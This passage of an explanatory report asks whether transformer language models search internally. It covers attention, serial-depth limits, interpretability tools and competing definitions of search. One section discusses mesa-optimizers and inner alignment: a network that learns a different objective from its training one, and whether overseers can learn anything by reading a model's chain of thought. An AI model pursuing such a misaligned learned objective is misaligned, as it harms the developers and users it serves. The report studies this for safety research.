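# Whether Transformer Language Models Implement Search over Structured Spaces

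## How transformers replaced recurrent networks, and how their computations are studied

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a unit of text, such as a word or part of a word. Nearly all large language models today use the transformer, a design that a group at Google introduced in 2017, or a close variant of it. A transformer sends the text through a fixed stack of layers. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one next-token prediction. To produce a longer text, a program appends the new token to the input and runs the network again.

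Classical programs use search for many of the tasks that people give transformer language models, such as finding a route or choosing a move in a game. Search here means representing options in a structured space, exploring them, and selecting one by some test or score. A structured space is a set of states linked by permitted moves, like the junctions of a maze or the positions of a chess game. Researchers disagree about whether transformers search in this sense. Some think that training instead produces many local rules, whose combined outputs give the answer without any exploration. The architecture rules out some kinds of search because transformers lack a feature of the recurrent networks they replaced.

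### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of it, the hidden state, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. At step t it computes

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is the vector for the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous word, and f is the same learned function at every step. In the simplest version, f multiplies the old state and the new word by learned matrices, adds the results and squashes the sum into a bounded range. After "the cat sat on the", the state holds everything the network has retained of those five words, and the prediction of the sixth depends on nothing else.

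This made training slow. Training compares the network's predictions with the actual next words and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The whole text is available from the start, so a computer could in principle process every position at once, but a recurrent network has to process them in order. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that h₂ cannot be computed until h₁ has been, nor h₃ until h₂ has been, and that the error signal has to travel back through the same steps in reverse. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and extra processors do not help.

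Recurrent networks also had trouble learning long-range links, and *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) explains why in detail. Suppose a word at step k matters for the prediction at step t. To learn this, training has to send an error signal back from t to k, and every step in between multiplies the signal by a matrix. These t − k multiplications can make the signal shrink or grow exponentially. Over fifty steps, a signal that shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step falls to about half a percent of its original size, and one that grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step becomes about 117 times as large. The paper shows that the signal from distant steps decays exponentially when the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix is below 1/γ in absolute value, where γ is the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for the common tanh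 function). It proposes a simple remedy for growing signals, scaling the gradient down whenever its size passes a threshold, but vanishing signals are the worse problem because rescaling cannot recover them.

A gated design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), eased the difficulty without removing it. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) reports that feeding an LSTM translator its source sentences backwards raised its BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6. (BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many word sequences a machine translation shares with human reference translations.) Reversal leaves the average distance between a source word and its translation unchanged, but it puts the opening words of the two sentences close together, which gives the error signal some short paths to start from. Since reversal adds no linguistic information, the gain suggests that distance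 had been hurting the translations considerably.

### Attention as an aid to recurrence

The neural translators of 2014 had two recurrent parts, an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. Between them passed a single vector of fixed length, whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck. They kept the encoder's state for every source word and gave the decoder a fresh mixture of those states for each word it wrote:

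cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the encoder's state at source word j. The weights αᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1, and a small network computes them by scoring each hⱼ against the decoder's current state. This weighting is called attention. When the model translated "European Economic Area" into French, the weight fell on "Area" for the first word, "zone", skipping two words, and then moved back one word at a time for the adjectives.

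When trained on sentences of up to 50 words, a model with attention scored 26.75 BLEU on an English–French test, compared with 17.82 for a plain model without it. An attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, which still beat the plain model trained on the longer ones. The plain model's scores fell sharply on long sentences, while those of the attention model trained on up to 50 words held up even beyond that length. The two systems shared their data and training procedure, but the attention model also had a larger encoder that read the sentence in both directions, so attention may not account for the whole gain, and the pattern across sentence lengths is better evidence for the bottleneck than the overall scores are.

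The word "search" can be misleading in this work. Bahdanau and colleagues named their model RNNsearch and wrote of a "(soft-)search" through the source sentence, by which they meant weighting all its words by relevance at once. Their system also used search in the stricter sense, with options, exploration and a score, but outside the network. To produce a translation, they used beam search, an ordinary program that keeps several partial translations, extends each of them and retains the most probable ones. Because a programmer wrote beam search, it is not evidence about whether a network can learn to search on its own.

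### The transformer

Researchers added attention to recurrent networks in 2014, but these networks still processed words one at a time during training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the recurrence and kept the attention. Its transformer was a translation model with a six-layer encoder and a six-layer decoder. Language models such as GPT-3 use only the decoder, and this report is about that version.

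The model first turns each token into a vector, which has 512 numbers in the 2017 base version. Attention alone takes no account of word order, so the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Vaswani and colleagues built these position vectors from sine and cosine waves of many wavelengths. They also tried learned position vectors, with nearly identical results. The sum then passes through the layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

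In the attention part, learned matrices turn each token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. The key works like a label on a position, the query like a description of the label wanted, and the value is the content that a match passes on. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the computation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

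The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Softmax turns each row of these scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials in that row. Multiplying these weights by V then gives each position a weighted average of the values.

The divisor √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of components in a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. At dₖ = 64, the size in the base model, scores are typically about 8 away from zero. Softmax over numbers so far apart puts nearly all the weight on one position, and its slope there is close to zero, so little error signal passes through it in training. Dividing by √dₖ reduces the typical distance from zero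 to about 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that these near-zero slopes were why unscaled dot products did worse when dₖ was large.

In a small example of one attention step, the text is "the cat sleeps" and each query, key and value is a vector of two made-up numbers, so √dₖ is √2, or about 1.41. The query at "sleeps" is (2, 0).

| Token | Key | Value | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight |
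|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1) | (4, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.045 |
| cat | (2, 1) | (0, 4) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.768 |
| sleeps | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.187 |

The exponentials add up to 22.03, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output at "sleeps" is 0.045 × (4, 0) + 0.768 × (0, 4) + 0.187 × (2, 2) = (0.55, 3.45). This is close to the value of "cat", so the position of the verb now carries information about its subject. Without the division by √2, the weights would have been 0.016, 0.867 and 0.117, which are more concentrated on "cat".

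A language model has to predict each token without access to it, so the decoder also needs a causal mask. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. If the query at "cat" is (1, 1), its scores are 1 for "the", 3 for "cat" and 1 for "sleeps". The mask removes the last score, so the weights are 0.196, 0.804 and 0. At "the", only "the" itself remains. No row of weights depends on another, so the computer calculates them all at once. The transformer gained its speed this way, because a text of a thousand tokens gives a thousand training predictions in one pass.

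Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. The base model has eight per layer. A single head has to blend everything into one average. In the 2017 experiments, a model with one head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting, although too many heads also lowered the score. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes heads as components that move information from some positions to others, and divides a head's work into two independent parts. The query and key matrices determine where the information comes from, while the other matrices determine what the head copies and in what form it arrives.

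The feed-forward part processes each position separately, so it can combine facts from two tokens only after attention has brought them to the same position. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the base model, the first matrix expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, and the second reduces it to 512 again.

Neither part replaces the vector that it works on. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, the vector at a position after layer l is

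hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + fˡ

with aˡ the output of attention and fˡ that of the feed-forward part (the equation leaves out a rescaling step). The running vector at each position is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. What a layer has written stays there until a later layer writes its negative. Space is tight, however. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below already outnumber the dimensions of the stream by about 100 to 1. Many pieces of information must therefore share the same dimensions, which is one reason why a residual stream is hard to interpret. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

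On the standard English–German translation test of the time, the larger 2017 model scored 28.4 BLEU, against 26.36 for the best earlier system, an ensemble of several models. For English–French, the paper reports 41.8 in its abstract and results table but 41.0 in its running text. Both figures beat every earlier single model, but only 41.8 beats the best ensemble. Training the larger model took three and a half days on eight graphics processors and an estimated 2.3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, less than a third of the number used to train the previous best English–German system. The base model trained in twelve hours and scored 27.3 on English–German.

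This advantage requires more computation on long texts, because attention compares all pairs of positions. For a text of n tokens and vectors of length d, the work per layer grows as n²d, against nd² for a recurrent layer. With d = 512, attention needs about a tenth as much computation as recurrence for a 50-token sentence, and about ten times as much for a 5,000-token document. Partly for this reason, recurrence has returned in hybrid models that combine it with attention. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron 3 Nano and Granite 4 among the open-weight hybrids. Raschka's *hybrid attention* describes a 60-layer Qwen3.5 model in which three out of four layers are a recurrent type called Gated DeltaNet. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), ordinary attention still performs the lookup in such hybrids, while the recurrent layers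 help construct the query.

### The cap on serial steps

Removing recurrence allowed transformers to process tokens in parallel, but it also reduced the number of steps they compute in sequence. A recurrent network reading a thousand words applies its function a thousand times in a row, each time to the previous result, while a 60-layer transformer applies only 60 layers in a row. Attention in layer 10 can use layer 9's outputs at the current and earlier positions, but it cannot use what layer 30 computed at an earlier position, because within a pass information moves only up the layers or towards later tokens. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps a transformer can compute in one pass when each step depends on the one before.

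Elhage and colleagues analyzed very small models with only attention layers, which show what each extra layer makes possible. With no layers, a model can predict the next token only from the current one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer, a token earlier in the text can also change what the model predicts after the current token. With two layers, models can form induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with a text in which the name Dursley, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", appears once, and which later breaks off at "Mr D". At the earlier "urs", a head in the lower layer writes into the residual stream that the previous token was "D". At the final "D", a head in the upper layer has a query that matches this information, so it attends to "urs" and copies that token into the prediction. Because the upper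 head uses what the lower head wrote, the mechanism needs two layers, and Elhage and colleagues found it only in models with at least two.

Counting layers is a rough way to measure this limit, since designs differ in how much computation each layer contains. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a more precise measure from complexity theory. It breaks the computation into elementary operations on one or two numbers and counts the longest chain of operations between one readable token and the next. Adding n numbers takes a chain of about log₂ n operations, because a machine can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, until one number remains. For a transformer with L layers, T tokens and vectors of length D, the longest chain grows as L(log T + log D). For a recurrent network, it grows as (L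 + T) log D. Longer texts therefore add proportionally more serial steps in a recurrent network but hardly any in a transformer. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the paper gives upper bounds ranging from 4,490 operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest one it covers. Because these bounds are calculated from a model's design, they cannot show how much of the available depth a trained model uses.

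Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer on a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ S + 17)

where both logarithms round up to whole numbers. A model with 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens gets 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the text adds 60 to this, whereas doubling the layers doubles it. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open models follows the layer count closely and has grown slowly over the years, with none of the open models that reason in text above 17,000. Kimi-K3 has more depth per layer than most, owing to its Gated DeltaNet layers. For closed models the public evidence is thin. OpenAI's chief scientist has put the depth of the company's frontier models, Astra included, within a factor of two of GPT-4.

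A transformer can run more layers in sequence than its stack contains by generating tokens. Each new token is fed into the first layer, so the next pass can build on a result from the top layer. Ten tokens allow a 60-layer model up to 600 layers in sequence. However, each token carries little information back to the first layer, at most about 16 bits for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, uses generated tokens in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a transformer has to put some of its reasoning into words when a task requires a long enough serial computation, which is why overseers can hope to learn something from reading it. Proofs establish the limits of a fixed stack more exactly, and designs that reuse layers or feed back vectors instead of tokens can loosen them.

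Within one pass, a model therefore cannot work through thousands of maze junctions one after another, with each move depending on the result of the last. It could still examine many junctions at once, because every layer operates on all positions and thousands of dimensions in parallel. Any search within a single pass must be wide and shallow, and a long step-by-step search would have to run through the tokens the model writes.

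### Tools for looking inside

Depth limits rule out some computations but don't show which ones a network performs. Its answers are also weak evidence, since a network could find a correct route through a maze by exploring or by following well-chosen rules. Researchers therefore examine the activations, the numbers that a network computes for a particular input. This field is called mechanistic interpretability, and Rai and colleagues describe its aim as turning a model's computations into algorithms that people can understand, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. Most of the evidence about search comes from five of the field's tools.

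A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, that researchers train to read information out of a network's activations. For example, they might train one on the residual stream of a model that has processed a description of a maze, to test whether the stream encodes which cells connect. If the probe succeeds on mazes it was not trained on, the stream contains the information, but the network may not use it. The information may be a by-product of some other computation, or a powerful probe may have computed the answer from simpler information in the stream. Training a probe also requires labelled examples, so researchers can find only what they thought to look for.

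Activation patching tests whether a particular activation causally affects a network's output. Researchers run the network on two inputs, replace one activation in the first run with its counterpart from the second, and see how the output changes. For example, the inputs might be "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If replacing the activation at one layer and position switches the answer from Rome to Paris, that activation carries the information about the city. The main weakness is that the result depends on the choice of inputs, because patching can only detect information that differs between them. Patching can also put the network in a state it would never reach by itself, where its behaviour may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

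Ablation is a blunter method, in which researchers remove a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, then measure what the network can no longer do. If removing a single head destroys a model's ability to continue repeated sequences, the head was probably necessary for that. If removing it has no effect, the head may still normally contribute, because other heads sometimes compensate for a missing one. Ablation can also make a component seem necessary when it isn't, since an output of zero may be so unusual that it disrupts later layers that never needed the component's information.

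The logit lens shows a transformer's provisional prediction at every layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. The method applies the final unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It can work because every layer adds to the same running vector, which tends to keep the format of the information stable. In GPT-2, the early layers often gave nonsense or words of the right grammatical type, and by the middle layers the eventual answer was usually among the leading candidates. There were exceptions, such as a passage that used "plasma" to mean a state of matter and then repeated it. The model correctly predicted the repeated word, but the lens showed it only in the last few layers.

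In that example, the lens also missed information the model had. The word must have been available in some form all along for the model to copy it, yet the lens showed no sign of it in most layers. According to the post, activations probably also hold information that no list of candidate tokens can display. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method gives implausible readings for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and nothing interpretable before layer 21 in the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo. The format of the information can change from layer to layer, so the final matrix decodes earlier layers incorrectly. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a separate translation for every layer, which makes it more reliable but also more like a probe, with a probe's weaknesses. The lens's output is also hard to interpret as evidence of search,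 because a ranked list of likely next tokens at layer 20 may look like a set of options under comparison when it could equally be an unfinished average of many rules.

Feature circuits come closest to a full account of how a model reaches an answer. A feature is a property of the input that a person can recognise and that the activations encode, such as "is an animal" for the token "dog". Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a transcoder to stand in for a feed-forward layer. The transcoder reproduces the layer's output from its input using a much larger set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. With a transcoder in place of every feed-forward layer, researchers can draw a graph of how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. For a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas,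 the graph might lead from a feature for Dallas to one for Texas and then to the answer, Austin.

The main weakness is that the graph describes the substitute model rather than the original. A transcoder never reproduces its layer exactly, and the difference goes into an error term that no one can interpret. The usual method also takes the attention weights from the original run as given and traces only what flows along them. It can therefore show that information moved from one token to another, but not why attention selected the token it came from. In a path-finding problem, this may be what needs explaining, because choosing where to attend can amount to choosing which node to visit next.

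## What would count as search inside a network

Probes and patching can show that a network holds and uses a piece of information. Whether that counts as search depends on the definition, and people who disagree about search in transformers often use different ones. The classical definition comes from handwritten programs that people could inspect line by line.

### Problem solving as search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, set out this meaning in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). They describe a problem as a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and solving it as generating candidates until one passes the test. The candidates come from a problem space, a structured space that contains the starting situation and the goal. In a maze, the test is whether a junction is the exit.

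Search is difficult because the number of possible routes grows so quickly. If every situation offers B moves, there are Bᴰ sequences of D moves, so three choices at each of twenty junctions already give about 3.5 billion routes. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search is no measure of intelligence. Chess programs of their time sometimes searched trees of a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Their limiting case was solving the equation AX + B = CX + D. A solver subtracts CX from both sides, subtracts B and divides by A − C. Each step removes one visible difference between the equation and the form "X = something". Newell and Simon still counted this as search, although the tree never branches and B is therefore one.

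They also assumed a machine that does roughly one thing at a time, and set aside systems that could examine every node of an exponentially growing tree in parallel. A transformer fits neither description, because it works on many positions at once but has a fixed width. A tree that triples at every step soon has more nodes than a transformer can examine in parallel.

A program can save effort by exploring promising situations first. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael showed how to do this without losing the best solution in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968), which introduced the algorithm A*. It gives every place n that it has reached a score:

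f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the lowest-cost route found so far from the start to n, and h(n), the heuristic, is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. On a road map, the heuristic can be the straight-line distance, since no route is shorter. A* repeatedly picks the waiting place with the lowest f and expands it, which means following its roads and scoring the places they lead to. If this reveals a lower-cost route to a place, A* lowers that place's g. It stops when the place with the lowest f is the goal.

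In this example, one-way roads connect six towns: S to A (length 3), S to B (5), S to C (2), A to B (1), B to G (4), C to D (2) and D to G (9). The start is S and the goal is G. The straight-line distances to G are 7 from S, 4 from A, 3 from B, 8 from C and 7 from D.

| Step | Town expanded | Towns now waiting, with g + h = f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | A: 3 + 4 = 7; B: 5 + 3 = 8; C: 2 + 8 = 10 |
| 2 | A | B: 4 + 3 = 7; C: 2 + 8 = 10 |
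| 3 | B | G: 8 + 0 = 8; C: 2 + 8 = 10 |
| 4 | none, since G has the lowest f | The route is S–A–B–G, with length 8 |

At step 2, A* found that going through A shortens the path to B from 5 to 4. It never expanded C, although C is the closest town to the start, and it never reached D. With h set to zero everywhere, A* would have found the same route, but only after expanding all five towns other than G.

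Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* always finds a shortest route if h never overestimates the remaining distance. Suppose A* were about to stop with a route that was too long. Some town on the best route would still be waiting to be expanded, with a correct g. Since its h is not too high, its f would be at most the length of the best route, which is lower than the f of the goal, so A* would have expanded this town first. An overestimate breaks the guarantee. If h at A were 9 instead of 4, A would have an f of 12, and A* would go through B directly and stop with a route of length 9 before expanding A.

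### Two uses of the word "heuristic"

In A*, the heuristic guides a search, but it can also replace one. A driver could use the same distances to always take the road to the neighbouring town closest to the goal. From S, this leads to B and then to G, a route of length 9. The driver keeps track of no other routes and so never finds out that the route through A is shorter.

Newell and Simon also discussed this replacement. They reported that a chess master recognises something like 50,000 patterns on the board, and that many of these bring a suitable move to mind directly. A network that works only through many local rules of this kind is a rule collection, usually called a "bag of heuristics".

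People arguing about learned search often conflate the two uses. In the comments on John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that search is computationally inefficient compared with heuristics. Wentworth found this confusing, because A* is a search that uses heuristics. But Shah's point still holds, because a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but the process that produced those plans would already have excluded nearly all the alternatives, and that process may be a collection of rules.

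The two uses also converge as heuristics improve. If h were exact and there were a single best route, A* would expand only the towns on that route, and an outside observer couldn't distinguish it from a driver with perfect rules.

### Four definitions and three test cases

Most of the recent debate started with a definition by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Good results alone do not make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the search through possible shapes. Training is itself a search through possible weights, so a network that also searches when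 it runs would be an optimizer produced by another optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer.

Abram Demski replied in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that this covers only half of what people mean by optimization. A selection process can try any option in its space, see how good it is, and try again, and only its final choice matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world, so every correction counts. Control can be powerful without any selection inside it. A missile may even track its target with a simple model of the world and compute its course from a formula.

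In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) note that examples of search all narrow a large space of candidates to a single solution that meets some criterion. They stress that the candidates need not look like solutions. A search could run over compressed descriptions. Chess masters, for example, remember groups of pieces as units, an advantage that disappears on random boards, and they think in terms such as "pin" that ignore exact squares. A search could also run over constraints. A chess player may look for threats, because any good plan has to deal with them, and someone planning a long trip can settle that it involves a flight before settling where to go. A researcher who looked inside a network only for candidate moves would miss both kinds of search.

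In the discussion below Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Wentworth defines a general search process by its inputs and outputs. It takes a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the objective. The important property is that one can retarget the process. For example, a route planner that accepts any two towns can find a way from Los Angeles to Seattle, and the same routine can handle the stretch from Los Angeles to Sacramento as a smaller problem.

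Applied to a thermostat, an image classifier and a chess engine that uses tree search, these definitions give different answers.

| Definition | Thermostat | Image classifier | Chess engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues: internal search, explicit objective | No. It has a target temperature but does not search | Not in general | Yes |
| Demski: selection | No. It is a controller | No. It gives one answer without trying others | Yes, as part of a controller |
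| NicholasKees and janus: shrinking a space of candidates | Barely. It has two options | It fits the wording, but intuitively should not count | Yes |
| Wentworth: retargetable and general | No. It accepts new temperatures but no other kind of goal | No. Its classes are fixed | Partly |

Wentworth treats the chess engine as only a partial case because so much of its strength is specific to winning. A commenter on his post imagined asking Stockfish, a leading engine, to maximize the number of pawns it ever has. Its tree search would still run, but its rules for judging whether a move helps to win and its stored endgame tables would be useless. Vendrov objected that Wentworth's definition is too broad. It includes Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard procedure that takes any system of linear equations and computes the answer without trying any candidates. Vendrov reserved the word "search"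 for processes that evaluate candidates, and called a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates.

Demski's distinction between selection and control is also unclear at the edges. A clever search has to decide which option to evaluate next, and since each evaluation takes time, that decision is a control problem. Conversely, one could describe a thermostat as selecting between "up" and "down". Demski came to suspect that the two terms may describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system.

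A single definition that covered every kind of search would have to be very broad. Gradient descent, the standard training method, keeps one candidate and adjusts it repeatedly. Binary search starts with all the candidates and discards half at each step. Other methods generate candidates at random and drop the bad ones. Roughly, all of these methods start with a set of options, use it to produce further sets, and end with a choice. The options may be actions, outcomes or points in between, singly or in groups. This definition is too broad to help a researcher decide what to look for in a network's activations, and many computations that fit it would have no consistent goal. It is more practical to look for particular steps of search, such as generating, evaluating or eliminating options.

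A definition of search that requires only options, scores and a choice is too broad for language models, because it covers scoring the whole vocabulary and picking the most likely token. That is search only in a weak sense. The unembedding produces all the scores at once, and the network does not try a token, work out what would follow and revise the score. Even a model with no transformer layers ranks its vocabulary this way.

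Attention matches a query to keys, much like looking up a word in an index. A single lookup explores nothing, but it could be one step of a search. For example, one head could find the neighbours of a junction, and a head in the next layer could use the result to find their neighbours. Every transformer uses attention, so counting a lookup alone as search would make every transformer a search system by definition.

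### Whether training should produce search

Before researchers had much evidence from inside networks, they argued about whether networks would learn to search. The main argument that they would is that a search procedure can have a short description. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long maze, where a procedure for solving any maze is shorter to describe than a list of every turn. If training favours simple solutions, it might produce the general procedure even from a single maze. Similarly, a chess program that looks ahead can be much shorter than a book of good openings.

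They add an argument from variety, with a small mathematical model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Training supplies P bits in total and has to prepare the network for N situations, each of which needs a completely different response. The network can contribute x bits in each situation by searching when it runs, but building a search that strong uses up f(x) of the training bits. The rest go into ready-made rules, spread over all N situations. The best amount of search is then

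x* = arg maxₓ [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 50x. With 10 situations, rules alone supply 100 bits in each, and every bit of search would displace 5 of them, so the best x is zero. With 1,000 situations, rules alone supply 1 bit in each, while using all of P for search supplies 20. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its weakest assumption is that nothing learned for one situation helps in another. A good rule of thumb helps in many situations, so the model leaves out the main strength of a collection of rules.

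The same paper contains much of the case against networks learning to search. Developers spend far more computation on training a model than on a single run of it, so it is generally more efficient to do the work in training and leave the network with "highly-tuned heuristics". Pressure to answer quickly also favors heuristics. Gradient descent may also have difficulty finding a search algorithm, because it moves in small steps that each have to help, and half a search algorithm may be of no use. Networks that can store intermediate results and return to them, as recurrent ones do, are better candidates for search.

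Vendrov objected more generally that the compactness argument measures simplicity by a program's length and ignores how long it runs. By that standard, shuffling a list at random until it is in order is an excellent way to sort it. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is limited, but gradient descent does not work under that constraint. It adjusts a computation of fixed size to get the best approximate answer. Vendrov pictured this computation as at most 50 serial steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions. Any part of it used to evaluate poor candidates is unavailable for a better direct policy.

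Transformers cap the number of serial steps, and NicholasKees and janus point out that a layer also cannot pass information to itself. A programmer can write an evaluation function once and call it a million times, but each transformer layer has separate weights. A network that evaluates options at ten successive layers therefore has to learn the evaluation ten times, so much of the compactness is lost. The objection is weaker for a wide search, because a layer applies the same weights at every token position and could evaluate many options in parallel if each had its own position.

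In reply to Vendrov, Wentworth also argued that a system can generate the good heuristics that efficient search needs in a general way, by dropping some of a problem's constraints. Without its walls, for example, a maze's shortest path is a straight line, and the length of that line is a usable heuristic for the real maze, whatever the start and goal. Wentworth further argued that search is recursive. Large problems break into smaller ones of the same kind, so a network benefits from one general routine that it can use on all of them. Within a single pass, however, no layer can call itself, which is the obstacle NicholasKees and janus described. The argument is more convincing for a model that writes out its reasoning, because every new token sends the computation through the same weights again.

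Another commenter defended the link between training and short programs, arguing that a simple behaviour leaves many weights free to take any value. More settings of the weights therefore produce it, and training is more likely to find one. Vendrov replied that gradient descent favours functions with a small norm (a measure of size), and that these need not have short descriptions. Someone else asked why a network had to either search or not, and expected networks to learn many heuristics and use them to search more efficiently. Vendrov agreed that there is a continuum, but would not call a process very search-like if it took five steps from an excellent starting point.

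The two sides agree about tasks with few regularities to exploit. Vendrov accepted that training might well produce search in such tasks, as with an agent in randomized mazes. Small transformers trained on random mazes or graphs are therefore a good place to look for search, but finding it there is weak evidence about language models, whose training text is full of regularities that rules can capture.

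### Why alignment researchers care

A network that searches for high-scoring options contains something that scores them. Training shapes the objective behind those scores only indirectly, so it may differ from the one the developers chose. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and either objective would produce perfect performance in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent looking for red things would navigate just as skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors. Inner alignment is their term for the task of matching the learned objective to the training objective.

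Search might also make the problem easier to fix. Wentworth proposed using interpretability tools to find a model's search process and its internal concept of what we want, such as the user's intention, and then making that concept the target of the search. If this worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, although people would still have to choose the right target. The proposal requires a search process that is separate enough to redirect, and Shah thought the important systems probably wouldn't have one. The Stockfish example also suggests that a redirected search might keep its machinery but lose the specialized heuristics that made it strong.

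Finding no search in a model would not show that it is safe. Demski noted that a powerful controller with no selection inside it could still be badly misaligned, though not through explicitly planned betrayal. Vendrov guessed that a search system is more likely than an equally capable control system to fail catastrophically in unfamiliar conditions, but he was unsure how much of the danger comes from search. Hubinger and colleagues left open whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent but unsafe objectives that worry them.

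### Four questions for the evidence

A* represents several routes, extends them, compares their scores and uses the comparison to choose which route to return. For each step, we can ask whether an experiment on a trained network shows the network carrying it out.

1. Are options represented? The activations should contain information about particular moves, nodes or plans that the network could choose. A probe can look for this, though it may miss options in a format that the researcher did not anticipate.

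2. Are several explored? The network should follow more than one option beyond its first step, either in sequence or side by side. A representation of a single later move is look-ahead, and a network could produce one by recognising a familiar pattern. Evidence about options that the network goes on to reject is especially useful here.

3. Are they compared? Something in the network should score or test the options using what the exploration found, such as whether a path reaches the goal. A ranking of next tokens is not enough, because every language model produces one.

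4. Does the output causally depend on this? NicholasKees and janus give the example of a probe that appears to read "king safety" from a chess network but may be picking up the number of pieces on the board, which is correlated with it. An intervention can separate the two, at least in principle. If a network chooses by comparing routes, then making its preferred route look blocked, and changing nothing else, should make it switch to the next best one.

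## What proofs say about transformers and graph search

An expressivity proof uses a transformer's design to establish what it could compute, whatever its training. A positive proof gives weights that solve a task, while a negative proof shows that no weights can, which also covers networks nobody has trained yet. Neither shows which weights training produces. A transformer that could search may have learned something else, so a positive expressivity proof is weak evidence about any particular trained model. A learnability proof fixes the training data, the starting weights and the update rule, then shows that training arrives at weights that solve the task.

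### The limit on a fixed number of layers

Most of these proofs concern reachability, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains a path from a given start to a given target. A network that reliably finds a path whenever one exists also solves this problem, so limits on solving reachability also apply to finding paths.

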